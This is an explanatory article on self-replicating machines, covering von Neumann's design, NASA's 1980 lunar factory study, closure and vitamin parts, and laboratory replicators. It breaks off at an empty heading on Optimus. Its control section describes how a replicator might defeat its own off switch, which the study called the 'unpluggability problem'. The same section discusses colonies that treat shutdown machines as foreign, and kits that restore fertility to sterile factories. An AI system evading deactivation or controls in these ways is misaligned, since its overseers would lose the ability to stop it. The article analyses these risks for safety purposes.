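# Risks from self-replicating autonomous machines, including space probes

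## What a self-replicating machine is and how it differs from a purpose-built robot

A self-replicating machine, or replicator, builds a working copy of itself, including the ability to copy again, from materials that it finds or that somebody supplies. Engineers design a purpose-built robot, such as a welding arm or a planetary rover, for a fixed task, and it comes from a factory that it could not itself reproduce. Both kinds of machine can run without a human operator, and both can injure people or break things. However, more welding arms appear only if somebody orders them, whereas a population of replicators grows until something stops it.

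Replicators in this full sense remain proposals. Taylor and Dorin's *Self-Reproducing Machines*, the opening chapter of a history of the idea, places most work on general-purpose hardware replicators at the stage of concepts and prototypes, though simple self-copying programs have existed since the 1950s. Engineers have suggested using replicators to mine asteroids, turn sea water into fresh water, and explore other star systems with probes that build more probes. Taylor and Dorin caution that the word "self" can mislead, because copying always involves both a structure and an environment that suits it. A machine that copies itself in a warehouse full of motors and computer chips may be unable to do so on bare rock. Engineers use the term closure for the share of its parts, materials and energy that a replicator can supply without outside help.

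Hopes and fears about replicators are based on the same three properties: their numbers can grow exponentially, they may be able to build many kinds of things, and a line of them can outlast any single machine. A replicator can have one of these properties without the others, and none of them is the same as evolution.

### Von Neumann's design

The mathematician John von Neumann gave the first worked-out design for a self-replicating machine in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture of September 1948. He started from a puzzle. Living things reproduce without losing complexity, and over long periods some of their descendants have become more complex. But a machine that builds another must in some way contain a complete description of it, along with equipment to read and follow that description. The builder ought therefore to be more complicated than the machine it builds,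 and each machine in a chain ought to be simpler than the last.

His solution borrowed from Alan Turing, who had shown in the 1930s that one computing machine can do the work of any other if it receives a description of the other on a tape. Turing's machine only makes marks on tape. Von Neumann wanted an output of machines, so he imagined a reservoir in which about a dozen kinds of simple part float in large numbers, and he put into it an assembly with four components:

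- a constructor, which takes the description of any machine, gathers parts and builds that machine;
- a copier, which takes any description and makes a second one like it, as a device for duplicating punched tape would, without acting on the contents;
- a controller, which switches the other two on in the right order;
- a stored description, a chain of parts that serves as the tape.

The constructor, copier and controller together make up the universal constructor, an abstract machine that can build anything whose description it receives. When it is given a description of itself, the controller starts the constructor, which reads the description and builds a second constructor, copier and controller, with an empty slot for a description. The controller then starts the copier, which duplicates the description, and puts the duplicate into the slot. Finally, the controller releases the new machine.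 Two identical machines now float in the reservoir, and each can repeat the process.

Von Neumann's machine uses its description twice, first as instructions to follow and then as text to copy. The description covers only the other three components. The new machine gets its own description from the copier, which does not need to interpret the text. If the description had to cover everything in the finished machine, it would have to include a description of itself, which would have to include another, without end. Von Neumann compared the description to a gene and the copier's work to the duplication of genetic material in a dividing cell, several years before biologists knew the structure of DNA. He also noted that the comparison is imperfect, because a natural gene probably holds general cues, while his machine needs a complete specification.

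Because the machine's description is both followed and copied, changes to it can also be inherited. If an accident alters one instruction, the constructor follows the altered version and builds a different body, and the copier duplicates it, so the offspring will pass the difference on. Such an inherited change to the description is called a mutation. Damage to the body alone, such as a bent gripper, may spoil the next copy but does not change the description.

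Most mutations would end the line, since an error in the instructions for the constructor, copier or controller usually leaves an offspring that cannot reproduce. Von Neumann pointed out an exception: the instructions can also describe a by-product, an additional machine that the replicator builds alongside each copy of itself. A mutation in that part of the instructions changes the by-product and leaves reproduction intact. He called this the typical non-lethal mutant. It is a problem for anyone who wants to use replicators, because the by-product is presumably why they wanted them, and it can become defective or disappear while the machines keep reproducing.

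Von Neumann's design assumes that finished parts float within the machine's reach. As Taylor and Dorin note in *From Idea to Reality*, he did not deal with fuel or energy and gave the machine no means of maintaining itself, so outside damage would easily disable it. He completed a detailed version only for a cellular automaton, a grid of squares in which each square changes state according to the states of its neighbours. One machine with its tape needed roughly 200,000 squares, and nobody ran even a simplified version on a computer until 1995. The design shows that a self-replicating machine is logically possible, but not how hard one would be to build out of metal and silicon.

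### The threshold of complexity

Von Neumann concluded that a machine below some minimum level of what he called "complication" can only make machines simpler than itself, while one above that level can make its equal or something more complex. Ordinary industry is below that level in this respect, because a car plant makes cars, which are far simpler than the plant and cannot build another one.

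The universal constructor can build machines at least as complex as itself because the complexity of the product comes from the description on its tape. To build something larger, the constructor needs a longer tape and more time, but it does not have to grow. The physicist Freeman Dyson, whom Taylor and Dorin quote, thought that biology confirmed this: as organisms became more complex, evolution modified and extended the genetic instructions but left the basic biochemical machinery unchanged.

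Von Neumann acknowledged that he had no exact definition of complication and no good estimate of the threshold for self-replication. In 1949 he guessed that the minimum would be in the millions of parts, if the parts were as simple as the ones he had in mind. The number depends on the choice of parts. A machine that assembles copies of itself from ready-made arms and computers needs few parts, because most of the complexity is already inside them.

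Although the design owes much to Turing, computing power does not guarantee the ability to replicate. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) proves this with a cellular automaton in which a pattern can carry out any computation but no pattern can replicate in more than a trivial way. Each computing unit marks the grid squares it passes over, and any other unit that enters marked territory or comes too close halts at once. The units can still compute, but they cannot pass information to one another, so none can write a working copy of itself into the space outside. The theorem concerns an artificial world with rules chosen to block replication, and it sets no limit on machines in the real world, where bacteria replicate. It does show that a system can have the ability to compute without the ability to reproduce. A very capable computer that has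 no way of making parts is on the same side of von Neumann's threshold as the car.

### Growth, versatility and durability

After *t* years, a factory that makes 10 robots a year has made 10*t* robots, whereas if a single replicator and all its descendants each make one copy a year, there are 2^*t* machines.

| Years | Robots from the factory | Replicators |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 32 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 |
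| 20 | 200 | 1,048,576 |
| 30 | 300 | 1,073,741,824 |

The factory is ahead for the first five years, but the self-replicating machines soon far outnumber its output after that. This result depends on the copies being able to replicate too. If one machine builds a copy each year and the copies cannot replicate, there are only eleven machines after ten years, as with a slow factory. The result also depends on the replication time, which is the time one machine needs to make one working copy. If that time is five years instead of one, the ten-year total falls from 1,024 to four. Any population also stops doubling once it runs short of materials, energy or space.

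Industry without replicators can also grow exponentially if it puts its profits into new factories, which is a fair objection to the table. The difference is how many human decisions that growth requires. Each new factory needs an owner who decides to pay for it, suppliers who agree to deliver and usually an official who signs a permit, and any of them can refuse. Replicators need one decision at the start, and their growth then continues if nobody acts. This feature also attracts engineers because, as Taylor and Dorin observe, the builders have to pay for only the first machine.

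A self-replicating machine's versatility comes from its constructor's ability to build whatever somebody describes to it, which is separate from its ability to copy itself. New software can change what a welding arm does within the limits of its joints and motors, but it cannot turn the arm into a drill or a radio dish. A replicator with a general constructor can make the drill, given the description, the right materials and sufficiently precise tools. Some replicators lack this versatility. Langton's loops, small patterns in a cellular automaton, reproduce themselves but cannot perform general computation or build arbitrary things. Conversely, a general-purpose workshop may be able to make almost anything but still be unable to make another workshop. Taylor and Dorin therefore distinguish replicators intended for manufacturing from those intended to evolve, though von Neumann's design would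 do both.

Durability belongs to the lineage, meaning a machine together with all its copies and their copies. Any one machine may be fragile. Suppose that each machine leaves two working copies with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves none, and that it then wears out in either case. Let *q* be the probability that the line from a single machine eventually dies out. That happens if the first machine fails, which has probability 0.1, or if it succeeds and the lines from both of its copies die out, which has probability 0.9 × *q*². Hence

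*q* = 0.1 + 0.9*q*²

The equation has two solutions, 1/9 and 1. The answer is 1/9, because the chance of extinction is 0.1 within one generation, 0.109 within two and 0.1107 within three, and it keeps rising towards 1/9 without exceeding it. Nearly all of the extinction risk lies with the first machine. Once a few dozen descendants are working, bad luck is very unlikely to eliminate them all.

With ten independent lines of self-replicating machines, the chance that all of them eventually die out is (1/9)^10, or about 3 in 10 billion. If ten purpose-built robots each have a 90 per cent chance of getting through any given year and nobody replaces them, the chance that any still run after fifty years is about 5 per cent, and it keeps falling towards zero.

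The calculation depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that a machine succeeds often enough. If *p* is its chance of leaving two working copies, the line dies out with probability (1 − *p*)/*p* when *p* is above one half, and is certain to die out when *p* is one half or less. At *p* = 0.6, a single line fails two times in three, and ten lines all fail with a probability of about 1.7 per cent, far higher than 3 in 10 billion. The second assumption is independence. Ten lines that share a description also share its design faults, and one unforeseen condition, such as the wrong kind of dust or a missing element, could end them all. The calculation also treats every descendant as the same sort of machine, but a line that survives for a very long time may end up consisting of machines that its builders would not recognise.

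### When copying leads to evolution

The comparison between machines and evolving species is older than any design for a replicator. The English writer Samuel Butler made it in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863, less than four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Butler argued that people were creating their own successors, and he called for "war to the death" against every machine. He thought machines were selected for their usefulness to people, much as animals are shaped by natural selection, and that they would depend on people to reproduce until they developed reproductive organs of their own.

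The economist Alfred Marshall came closer to the modern idea in a paper he read to a Cambridge discussion club in about 1867. The passage, reprinted in Taylor and Dorin's *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, describes a machine that makes others like itself. Its descendants vary slightly by accident, and those best suited to their surroundings supply themselves with fuel most easily and stay active longest. Marshall concluded that natural selection would then be fully at work.

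His sketch contains most of what natural selection requires. Members of a population must vary, their offspring must inherit the features that vary, and those features must affect how many offspring they leave. Self-replication alone doesn't guarantee any of these conditions. If every copy is perfect, there is no variation. If machines differ only through wear and damage, their copies don't inherit the differences. If inherited differences don't affect how many copies a machine leaves, they become more or less common by chance, and the population doesn't adapt.

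The biologist Richard Dawkins named three qualities that decide how well a replicator does, in his book *The Selfish Gene* of 1976. He used the word more widely than engineers do, for "anything in the universe of which copies are made", which takes in a gene as well as a machine. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, list the three:

- fecundity, the number of copies that a replicator produces;
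- fidelity, how exactly a copy matches its parent;
- longevity, how long the replicator lasts, above all in the form of its copies.

Fecundity produces the exponential growth in the table, and longevity is the durability of the lineage. Very poor copying ruins a lineage and perfect copying stops its evolution, but fidelity between these extremes produces variation that selection can act on. Machines could also depart from the biological pattern. Freitas and Merkle report a remark by the philosopher Robert Brandon that a self-repairing replicator might change structurally without passing those changes to its copies.

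The three Darwinian conditions are enough for a population to adapt, but they do not by themselves produce machines of growing ability. In the early 1950s the mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli studied numbers that copied themselves along a row of squares and mutated when two of them tried to enter the same square. According to Taylor and Dorin, the population adapted to its conditions and then settled down, and Barricelli complained that his numbers would never become anything more than numbers. More elaborate forms appeared only after he changed the rules so that each number needed a neighbour's help to reproduce.

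Adaptation can still be a problem. In a hypothetical population of 1,024 replicators, each machine copies itself once a year and spends half its effort on a task for its owners. A mutation in one machine deletes the instructions for the task, and its replication time falls to six months. After ten years, the mutant has a little over a million descendants, about as many as the other 1,023 machines combined. The mutant line gains because it copies faster, which doesn't require any machine to want anything. The builders' purposes affect the outcome only if they affect the rate of copying.

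The obvious remedy is more accurate copying, and engineers can improve accuracy a great deal. In the discussion after his lecture, von Neumann considered a machine that makes one error in 10^10 operations and has to perform 10^12 of them. Alone, it would make about a hundred errors. Three such machines that compare results after every step and go with the majority would have one chance in 33 million of making a mistake in the whole job. But a large enough population would still contain errors. If copying a description took 10^12 operations, a population that had grown from one machine to a billion would have made about a billion copies, and on von Neumann's figures about thirty of them would contain an error. Most of those thirty machines would probably be unable to reproduce. More checking would reduce the number further, though never to zero, and von Neumann noted that any machine that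 checks another makes errors of its own.

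## NASA's 1980 design for a lunar factory that copies itself

In the summer of 1980, NASA and the American Society for Engineering Education brought engineers and academics to the University of Santa Clara in California for ten weeks. One team asked what a replicator would need if it had only lunar soil and sunlight, instead of the finished parts that floated within reach of von Neumann's machine. Richard Laing, who had worked on the theory of self-copying automata, led the team, and Robert Freitas was a member. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) published the findings. Freitas and Merkle quote a contemporary as saying that the idea of self-replicating robots already had "acid-tongued opponents as well as supporters".

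The team argued that the factory should run without human workers, who would be expensive to support on the Moon and in some danger there. But any factory eventually exhausts the minerals around it, wears out or stops making what people want. If the factory could build its own successors, people wouldn't have to return to the Moon to replace it.

### The seed and its growth

The team considered two designs. In one, which Georg von Tiesenhausen and Wesley Darbro had worked out for NASA, a complete factory builds three copies of itself and then gives up replication to make products. Three generations give 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 factories, and growth ends there by design. The other begins with a seed factory, the smallest set of machines from which a full self-replicating factory can grow. In *Feasibility*, the engineering section of their report, the team gave the seed eight subsystems:

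- a network of radio beacons, by which the mobile robots find their position;
- five paving robots, which melt the soil into basalt slabs with focused sunlight to make a foundation;
- mining robots, which dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around the factory;
- a chemical plant, which sorts the soil into minerals and extracts the elements, mainly with hydrofluoric acid;
- a fabrication plant, which turns these materials into parts;
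- an assembly plant, which puts the parts together;
- a central computer, partly buried as protection against radiation;
- a canopy of solar cells over the whole site.

The seed would weigh 100 tons, very roughly what four Apollo missions could have carried to the Moon. The team chose this figure partly because NASA could plausibly land that much, and partly because some equipment does not shrink well. For example, the smallest practical acid plant weighs about a ton, and the design needs two. The team's separate estimates for the subsystems added up to between 63 and 146 tons. They took this as tentative evidence that the design was feasible, though they called their numbers "only crude estimates".

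After landing, the robots would spend one working year levelling and paving the site and unpacking the rest, until the seed formed a disc 120 metres across. From then on, the team assumed, it could make 100 tons of its own components every working year, which gives a replication time of one year. This was another trial value, and all the growth figures depend on it. If each factory builds its own copies, the number of factories *N* after *T* working years follows

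*T* = 1 + log₂ *N*

which is yearly doubling after a year of setting up. The team also considered what would happen if all the existing factories worked together on each new one, so that every copy took less time than the last. For this they used

*T* = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*

The sum grows like the natural logarithm of *N*, so the number of factories grows about 2.7-fold each year instead of doubling. The sum slightly overstates the speed of growth, because it allows a lone factory only half a year to make its first copy.

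| Working years | Calendar years | Factories, each building its own copies | Factories, all building together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 16 | 83 |
| 10 | 20 | 512 | 12,367 |
| 15 | 30 | 16,384 | 1,835,426 |
| 18 | 36 | 131,072 | 36,865,517 |

The study claims that output could reach a million tons a year after ten working years and about 4 billion after eighteen, roughly the industrial output of all humanity at the time. A working year takes two calendar years in the team's table, presumably because the solar cells are in darkness for half of every lunar month. The output figures come from the table's last column, which assumes that all the existing factories work together on each new one. This would require a great deal of coordination, since a million factories would have to finish the next one in about half a minute. If each factory builds its own copies instead, output after eighteen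 working years is 13 million tons a year, about 1/280 as much.

Lack of room also limits growth. About 3 billion seeds would cover the whole Moon, and a factory surrounded by its own copies has nowhere to build another. Two participants calculated that tightly packed units can double only for as many generations as each unit has sides, after which growth becomes quadratic. The team thought transport routes through the colony could postpone this limit.

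### Limiting numbers and switching the factory off

Freitas and Gilbreath treat the Moon as a much safer site than the Earth because nobody lives there. A compact replicator loose on the Earth could compete with people for living space and energy, and could smother them in its waste.

The team proposed two controls for factories. The stored instructions could include a cutoff command that counts generations and ends replication after a set number. Controllers on Earth could also send a signal on a reserved channel to cut the main power line of one factory or all of them. A power cut ought to work better on factories than on organisms, because a factory generates its power centrally and distributes it, while every living cell generates its own energy. However, a mutation could delete the cutoff command, which is part of the description that each factory copies, and the power cut depends on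 a receiver that the factory itself builds and maintains.

The team was less confident about small replicators, weighing between 100 kilograms and 10 tons, whose numbers might become "difficult to stop". One remedy was to build predators, machines that would dismantle either one kind of replicator or any unfamiliar machine they met. The team argued that a steady supply of predators could contain an exponentially growing population, provided that destroying a machine took far less time than building one. It also matters how soon the predators start. Suppose that the replicators grow at a rate *r*, and that new predators enter service steadily, so that the number of replicators they destroy per year rises by *c* every year. The population *N* then follows

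d*N*/d*t* = *rN* − *ct*

and it dies out only if it starts below *c*/*r*². For replicators that double every year, *r* is 0.69. If ten new predators enter service each year and each dismantles fifty replicators a year, *c* is 500 and the threshold is about 1,040. Predators sent against 1,000 replicators eventually eliminate them, whereas predators sent against 1,100 never catch up. The team preferred to design the limit in from the start, for instance with machines that become infertile or report for disassembly when they are crowded.

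The machine might learn to get round any of these controls, which the team called the "unpluggability problem". They concluded that a machine would need at least four abilities to discover and defeat a disabling mechanism inside itself: forming new concepts, inspecting itself, writing its own programs, and rebuilding or rewiring its own parts. A machine that lacked any of these probably could not escape deactivation. The team did not settle whether having all four would be enough.

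A remote factory, however, needs most of these abilities for its ordinary work. It has to inspect and rebuild its own parts to repair itself, and the team expected that any machine able to reproduce in unstructured surroundings would also need to reprogram itself to some extent. Hiding the off switch would not help much, since Laing had shown that a machine could in principle reproduce by examining its own structure. The team also saw that people might be unwilling to use even a switch that worked perfectly. They asked whether anyone could "unplug" the Social Security Administration, and a lunar factory that supplied much of the Earth's industry would be similarly hard to shut down.

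The designers also expected trouble from natural selection. If a machine happened to repair machines like itself and dismantle others, its kind would spread, even though nobody had programmed that preference. Other machines could then get repairs and materials by imitating the signals that those machines used to recognize their own kind. Such a colony might well treat a machine sent from Earth to shut it down as foreign.

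### Closure and the last few per cent

The design assumes that the factory can make everything it contains. The team called this requirement closure and divided it into three kinds. Matter closure means that the factory can obtain all the materials it needs and make every part from them. Energy closure means that it can generate enough power, in the right form. Information closure means that it can direct all the work itself. A factory that made every part from lunar soil would still lack information closure if people on Earth had to supervise it. Even a fully closed factory would need soil and sunlight from outside.

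Nothing in logic rules out full closure, but filling one gap can open others. A factory that cannot make ball bearings needs a grinding machine, and then has to be able to make the parts of the grinding machine. If each part on the original list requires on average *m* new parts, and each of those requires *m* more, the list grows by a factor of

1 + *m* + *m*² + … = 1/(1 − *m*)

when *m* is less than 1. It doubles if *m* is 0.5 and becomes twenty times as long if *m* is 0.95. If *m* is 1 or more, it never ends. Human industry as a whole evidently has a finite list, because its machines make all its other machines. But the team acknowledged that nobody knew the minimum size of a self-sufficient "machine economy".

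They could put numbers on one part of the problem, the supply of chemical elements. For each element *n*, they calculated how many kilograms of lunar soil the factory must process to make one kilogram of new factory:

*R*ₙ = *O*ₙ / (*E*ₙ*I*ₙ)

Here *O*ₙ is the element's share of the factory's mass, *I*ₙ is its share of the soil, and *E*ₙ is the fraction that processing recovers, which the team set at 93 per cent. Lunar soil is 6.8 per cent aluminium, so a machine that is 30 per cent aluminium needs about 5 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine. Copper makes up only 14 parts per million of the soil, so if the same machine is 1 per cent copper, it needs about 750 kilograms of soil per kilogram. A factory that processes 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of its own mass gets all the aluminium it needs but only about 2 per cent of the copper. Although it may be 99 per cent complete by mass,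 it may not work without the rest of its copper.

The team's factory used only 18 elements and could get all its materials from lunar soil by processing 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. A factory using the 84-element mix of American industry would need almost 3,000 kilograms. In both cases, obtaining the first 90 per cent of the materials required no more than 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. The team therefore suggested that it might be cheaper to stop at 90 to 95 per cent and import the rest from Earth as "vitamins", the components that a replicator needs but cannot make.

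The study team estimated 100 per cent closure for materials, which would require more digging. Later writers often attribute a closure of 90 to 96 per cent to the study, but the team was quoting that range from earlier work on space factories that did not replicate, as Freitas and Zachary (1981) confirm in a paper on the same design.

But the factory would still have to turn its silicon into computer chips. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix on the Lunar Manufacturing Facility, states that a rigorous demonstration of parts closure was "beyond the scope of the present study". That would have required listing every part in the seed and showing that the seed could make enough of each within a year. The team guessed that the seed would have about a million parts of perhaps a thousand kinds, and argued that most would resemble the bolts, shafts, springs and pipes of ordinary machines.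 These would be made by casting in plaster moulds, depositing metal vapour, extruding fibres and cutting with lasers. One casting robot would have to prepare a mould every thirty seconds, all year.

Electronics needed a separate plant. The appendix gives its mass as 7 tons, and *Feasibility* gives 3 tons. The other subsystems already add up to 63 tons, the lower estimate for the whole seed, so that estimate appears to leave this plant out.

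Measuring closure by mass understates the remaining task, because the usual vitamin parts, such as chips, bearings and precision instruments, weigh little but are very hard to make. A chip weighs only a few grams, but to make its own chips, the factory would also have to reproduce the equipment that purifies materials and places them with extreme precision.

### Marinko's objections and Ellery's programme

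Peter Marinko, a metallurgist in Uppsala who has worked in industrial process engineering, thinks most discussions of replicators treat this stage too briefly. *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (Marinko, 2026) is about interstellar probes that get their raw materials from asteroids, and some of his objections apply better to them than to a factory on the Moon.

He argues that digging up ore is the easy part of asteroid mining. Plants on Earth then use gravity, water and air to concentrate the useful elements. Electrostatic or magnetic separation might work without them, but nobody has demonstrated either at industrial scale in microgravity, and both work badly on fine, clinging, electrically charged dust. The Moon at least has some gravity. The NASA design relied on sorting the grains in an electric field and then dissolving them in hydrofluoric acid. The factory would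 have to recover nearly all of that acid after each use, because lunar soil contains only about 170 parts per million of fluorine and 55 of hydrogen.

Furnaces need heat-resistant linings, which are themselves made in furnaces. Marinko knows of no study that works through this circular dependency at the level of actual industrial processes. The NASA team did choose a lining material, alumina, which their acid process would produce in quantity and which can withstand about 2,100 kelvin. A seed would also arrive with its furnaces already lined, so it would only have to make new linings before the old ones wore out. This makes the problem easier, but it does not provide the complete flowsheet Marinko is asking for, in which the factory recovers every chemical.

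Marinko's strongest objection is that the parts the factory could not make for itself are the hardest ones to make: semiconductors, precision bearings, sensors and insulation. He repeats the claim that the NASA study assumed 90 to 96 per cent closure, which is wrong in detail, but his argument doesn't depend on the number. Even insulation is nearly always an organic polymer on Earth and depends on a petrochemical industry. The NASA team proposed to wrap wires in spun basalt thread. Marinko accepts that glass fibre, ceramics and mica can insulate, but objects that they are brittle and heavy, and that applying them to fine wires requires quite different processes. One reader replied that some asteroids contain 3 to 5 per cent organic material. Lunar soil has only about 100 parts per million of carbon, so the Moon is a worse site than those asteroids for making organic insulation.

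Marinko is more pessimistic about chips. A modern chip plant uses tens of thousands of specialised inputs, and he suspects that fitting such a plant into a 100-ton seed "may be the entire problem". One reader expected engineers to overcome both obstacles but still considered chips a much bigger one than furnace linings.

He also argues that machines age. Radiation damages their materials, solder joints slowly change, thin metal whiskers grow across circuits, and the repair equipment deteriorates too. Engineers have almost no evidence of how machines hold up beyond about fifty years, while an interstellar voyage could take tens of thousands. Ageing is therefore a serious objection to probes, but a weak one to a lunar factory, which would need to last only long enough to replace itself. The NASA team assumed this would take two calendar years.

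The engineer Alex Ellery, of Carleton University in Ottawa, is more optimistic. NASA did not take the 1980 project forward, as Taylor and Dorin recount in *More Recent Developments*, but Ellery has continued to work on replicators that use only lunar materials. He proposes replacing the plaster moulds with 3D printers that can handle plastic, metal, glass and ceramic. He regards the electric motor as a key hurdle. Printers, drills and rovers all need motors to move, so a printer that could make motors could make a large part of another printer. In 2016 he concluded that, although many problems remained, "there appear to be no fundamental hurdles".

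Ellery's group has 3D-printed motors and tested a rover's control software while prospecting for minerals at an asbestos quarry in Quebec. It has not made the switching devices in a processor. In *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting in Net Present Value*, Ellery calls printing actuators and electronics a "prospect" and says self-replication technology is still under development.

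The 1980 team proposed four stages of development. In phase A, a robot assembles a copy of itself from finished parts, and the copy must then do the same, which the team called the fertility test. In phase B, the robot also assembles useful products. In phase C, it is supplied only with bars, sheets and ingots and must make its own parts. In phase D, it starts from soil. Printing a motor from prepared materials is part of phase C, but a complete phase C machine would also have to make its own electronics and printer.

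Marinko and Ellery disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Marinko accepts that physics permits replication, and Ellery accepts that many problems are unsolved. They disagree about how much equipment a factory needs before its list of parts stops growing, which nobody has measured. On present evidence, a lunar factory that makes most of its own mass seems much closer to being achievable than one that makes its own computers. According to *More Recent Developments*, Philip Metzger and colleagues proposed in 2013 to start with machines that replicate only in part, under remote control from Earth, and to make them more self-sufficient in stages. They also argued that ice at the lunar poles had removed one obstacle, because with it the Moon has every element that industry needs.

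### Control through the supply of parts

Partial closure changes how a population of replicators grows. If a factory of 100 tons has a closure of *C*, each copy needs 100(1 − *C*) tons of vitamin parts. Suppliers who send *S* tons a year therefore allow at most

*S* / [100(1 − *C*)]

new factories a year. With 40 tons a year, that is 10 new factories at 96 per cent closure. The number of factories then grows in a straight line, like the output of an ordinary robot plant. For the population to keep doubling, the shipments would have to double too, and somebody would have to pay for them each time.

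Whoever supplies the vitamin parts can stop this growth by withholding them. This would work even if the factory ignored its receiver or rewired its switch, either of which could defeat a power cut from Earth. Existing factories would keep running until their own vitamin parts wore out. Freitas and Merkle later suggested deliberately controlling the supply of materials as a safeguard.

As closure rises, suppliers have less control over how many copies can be made. The same 40 tons allows 40 new factories at 99 per cent closure and 400 at 99.9 per cent, and at 100 per cent the limit disappears. Stockpiles become more dangerous in the same proportion, because the same store of parts lasts for more copies. Engineers also have a strong commercial reason to raise closure, since whatever the factory makes for itself doesn't have to be launched. The suppliers' remaining power would depend on which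 parts the factory still couldn't make. A factory at 99.9 per cent that could not make processors would depend completely on whoever sold them, while one that lacked only a rare alloy might find a substitute.

Withholding a component that a factory needs to copy itself prevents replication only if no one else can supply it. The 1980 team imagined a company selling infertile "mule" factories, which could manufacture goods but lacked software or a process essential to replication. They expected a black market in "bootstrap kits" that would restore fertility, and doubted that any government or company could contain the technology for long. Withholding software would give the least protection, because one leaked copy could serve every factory, whereas smugglers would have to deliver more chips for each new machine.

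## Robots that build robots, from laboratory machines to the plans of 2026

Engineers have built machines that make copies of themselves, but only from finished parts that somebody puts within reach. These machines belong to the first of the NASA team's four stages of development. The boldest plans of 2026 rely instead on the idea that robots and factories could reproduce as a group, even if no machine in the group can copy itself. The main danger would then come from whoever owns the group, even if every machine worked as intended.

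### Copying from finished parts

The best-known self-copying robot is a stack of four cubes, each about 10 centimetres across. Victor Zykov and three colleagues at Cornell University described it in *Self-Reproducing Machines*, a paper published in *Nature* in May 2005. Each cube has two halves that swivel against each other along a diagonal, so a stack can bend over. Electromagnets on the faces let the cubes grip and release one another.

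According to the university's press release, *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005), the stack first sets its top cube on the table. The other three cubes then fetch new cubes from "feeding stations" and add them to the new stack. A robot cannot reach over another of the same height, so the half-built copy helps by standing itself up. The process takes about two and a half minutes. People only have to refill the two feeding stations, according to a caption from the paper, which the blogger pmokeefe (2005) reproduced in *Robotics*.

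The Cornell robot builds a second robot from four new cubes. Each cube comes with its own motor, magnets, microprocessor and complete program for replication, and the table supplies the power. The robot therefore copies only the arrangement of cubes, without making any of the difficult parts or copying a description of itself. In von Neumann's design, an altered instruction passes to all later copies. A fault in one Cornell cube's program could not spread this way, because each new cube already has its own program.

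The press release describes one robot making one copy. Zyga (2007), in *Simplicity may be key to robotic self-reproduction*, reported on a later version that used a dispenser to drop the cubes, but copying "through several generations" was still an ideal. Hod Lipson, who ran the Cornell laboratory, also acknowledged practical difficulties in making robots with more cubes, according to Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves*.

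Lipson regards self-replication as a matter of degree. He and a colleague pointed out that rabbits replicate well in a forest, poorly in a desert and abysmally in deep space. The Cornell group developed a measure that gives a lower value if the copies are imperfect, if the copying depends heavily on the surroundings, or if the replicator is very simple. A robot made of four cubes that needs a powered table and a supply of fresh cubes must score near the bottom.

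Living cells have managed more generations. Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues took stem cells from frog embryos (*Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, 2021). In salt water, about 3,000 of these cells stick together in a ball and grow hair-like cilia, which make the ball swim. These balls are widely known as xenobots, but Blackiston avoids the word as non-technical, while Kriegman treats it as a synonym for "reconfigurable organism" (glossary in Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues, *Biological Robots*).

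The experimenters put twelve of these balls into a dish with about 60,000 loose stem cells. The swimming balls pushed some of the loose cells into piles, and a pile of at least 50 cells could develop into a new swimming ball in about five days. No new balls formed in dishes that had only loose cells. In four trials out of five, copying stopped after one generation, and in the fifth it stopped after two. Each generation was smaller and less numerous than the last, until the offspring were too small to swim.

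Kriegman and colleagues then used an evolutionary algorithm to search for a better parent shape in simulation. It found a C shape, which collects loose cells in its opening. Three trials with C-shaped parents produced two, three and four generations, though a fungal infection ended the two-generation trial early. The C-shaped parents made larger offspring, which kept the line going for longer, but the offspring were ordinary balls, so an experimenter had to carve each new C with a cautery wire and forceps.

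People did much of the other work. They made the loose cells by cutting tissue from 30 embryos and separating it. After each round of copying, they moved the offspring to a clean dish, let them mature for five or six days, picked out the twelve largest and gave them fresh cells. They could end the process at any time by withholding the cells.

The team also simulated useful work. Swarms that copied themselves among loose wires happened to complete circuits, and after 50 rounds they had switched on 5,024 small lights. A robot arm that switched on four lights per round would have reached 200. But the swarms' output grew only with the square of time, which is slower than exponential growth, even though they received new cells throughout. Kriegman and colleagues note that the supply of cells would also have to grow faster and faster, which they consider feasible because one female frog can lay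 thousands of eggs a day.

Lipson's group at Columbia University later built robots that grow. In *Robot Metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024) require that such a robot get physical help only from robots made of the same components, and that its only supplies be energy and more of those robots or their parts. Their basic part is a bar that extends from 28 to 43 centimetres, with a magnet at each end that can attach at a wide range of angles. A single bar can only crawl forwards and backwards.

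In the main experiment, six bars formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which joined to make a flat diamond with a tail. The diamond crawled off a ledge and folded itself against an obstacle into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh bar as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster on a slope. An operator controlled every physical run from a keyboard. Over 37 attempts at the fold, the team moved the obstacle and flattened the carpet while the operator learned the controls. The fold first succeeded on the sixth attempt after the last adjustment.

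Wyder and colleagues suggest that the bars could also grow by chance, without an operator. In 2,000 simulated runs with random commands, 44 per cent produced the diamond with a tail, but none produced a tetrahedron. The team argues that more runs would have produced one, because the physical robot managed it after a few attempts, but this is weak evidence because a person was steering those attempts.

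The experiment that came closest to reproduction used a tetrahedron with an extra bar as a walking stick, standing on a raised platform. It reached the stick down through a slot and lifted the point where a star and a triangle met, until the loose bars could connect into a second tetrahedron. Once the team had settled on the set-up, this worked in three of ten attempts. The new tetrahedron had no walking stick, so it would have needed another bar before it could help to make a third. Each bar also contains more than $200 worth of materials, including motors and batteries that no robot in the experiment could make.

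All three systems stop growing when people stop supplying parts. They are also a long way from evolving. Taylor and Dorin note in *More Recent Developments* that physical replicators copy themselves so slowly, and need such specialised surroundings, that significant evolution in practice would require much more research.

### Musk's claims for Optimus

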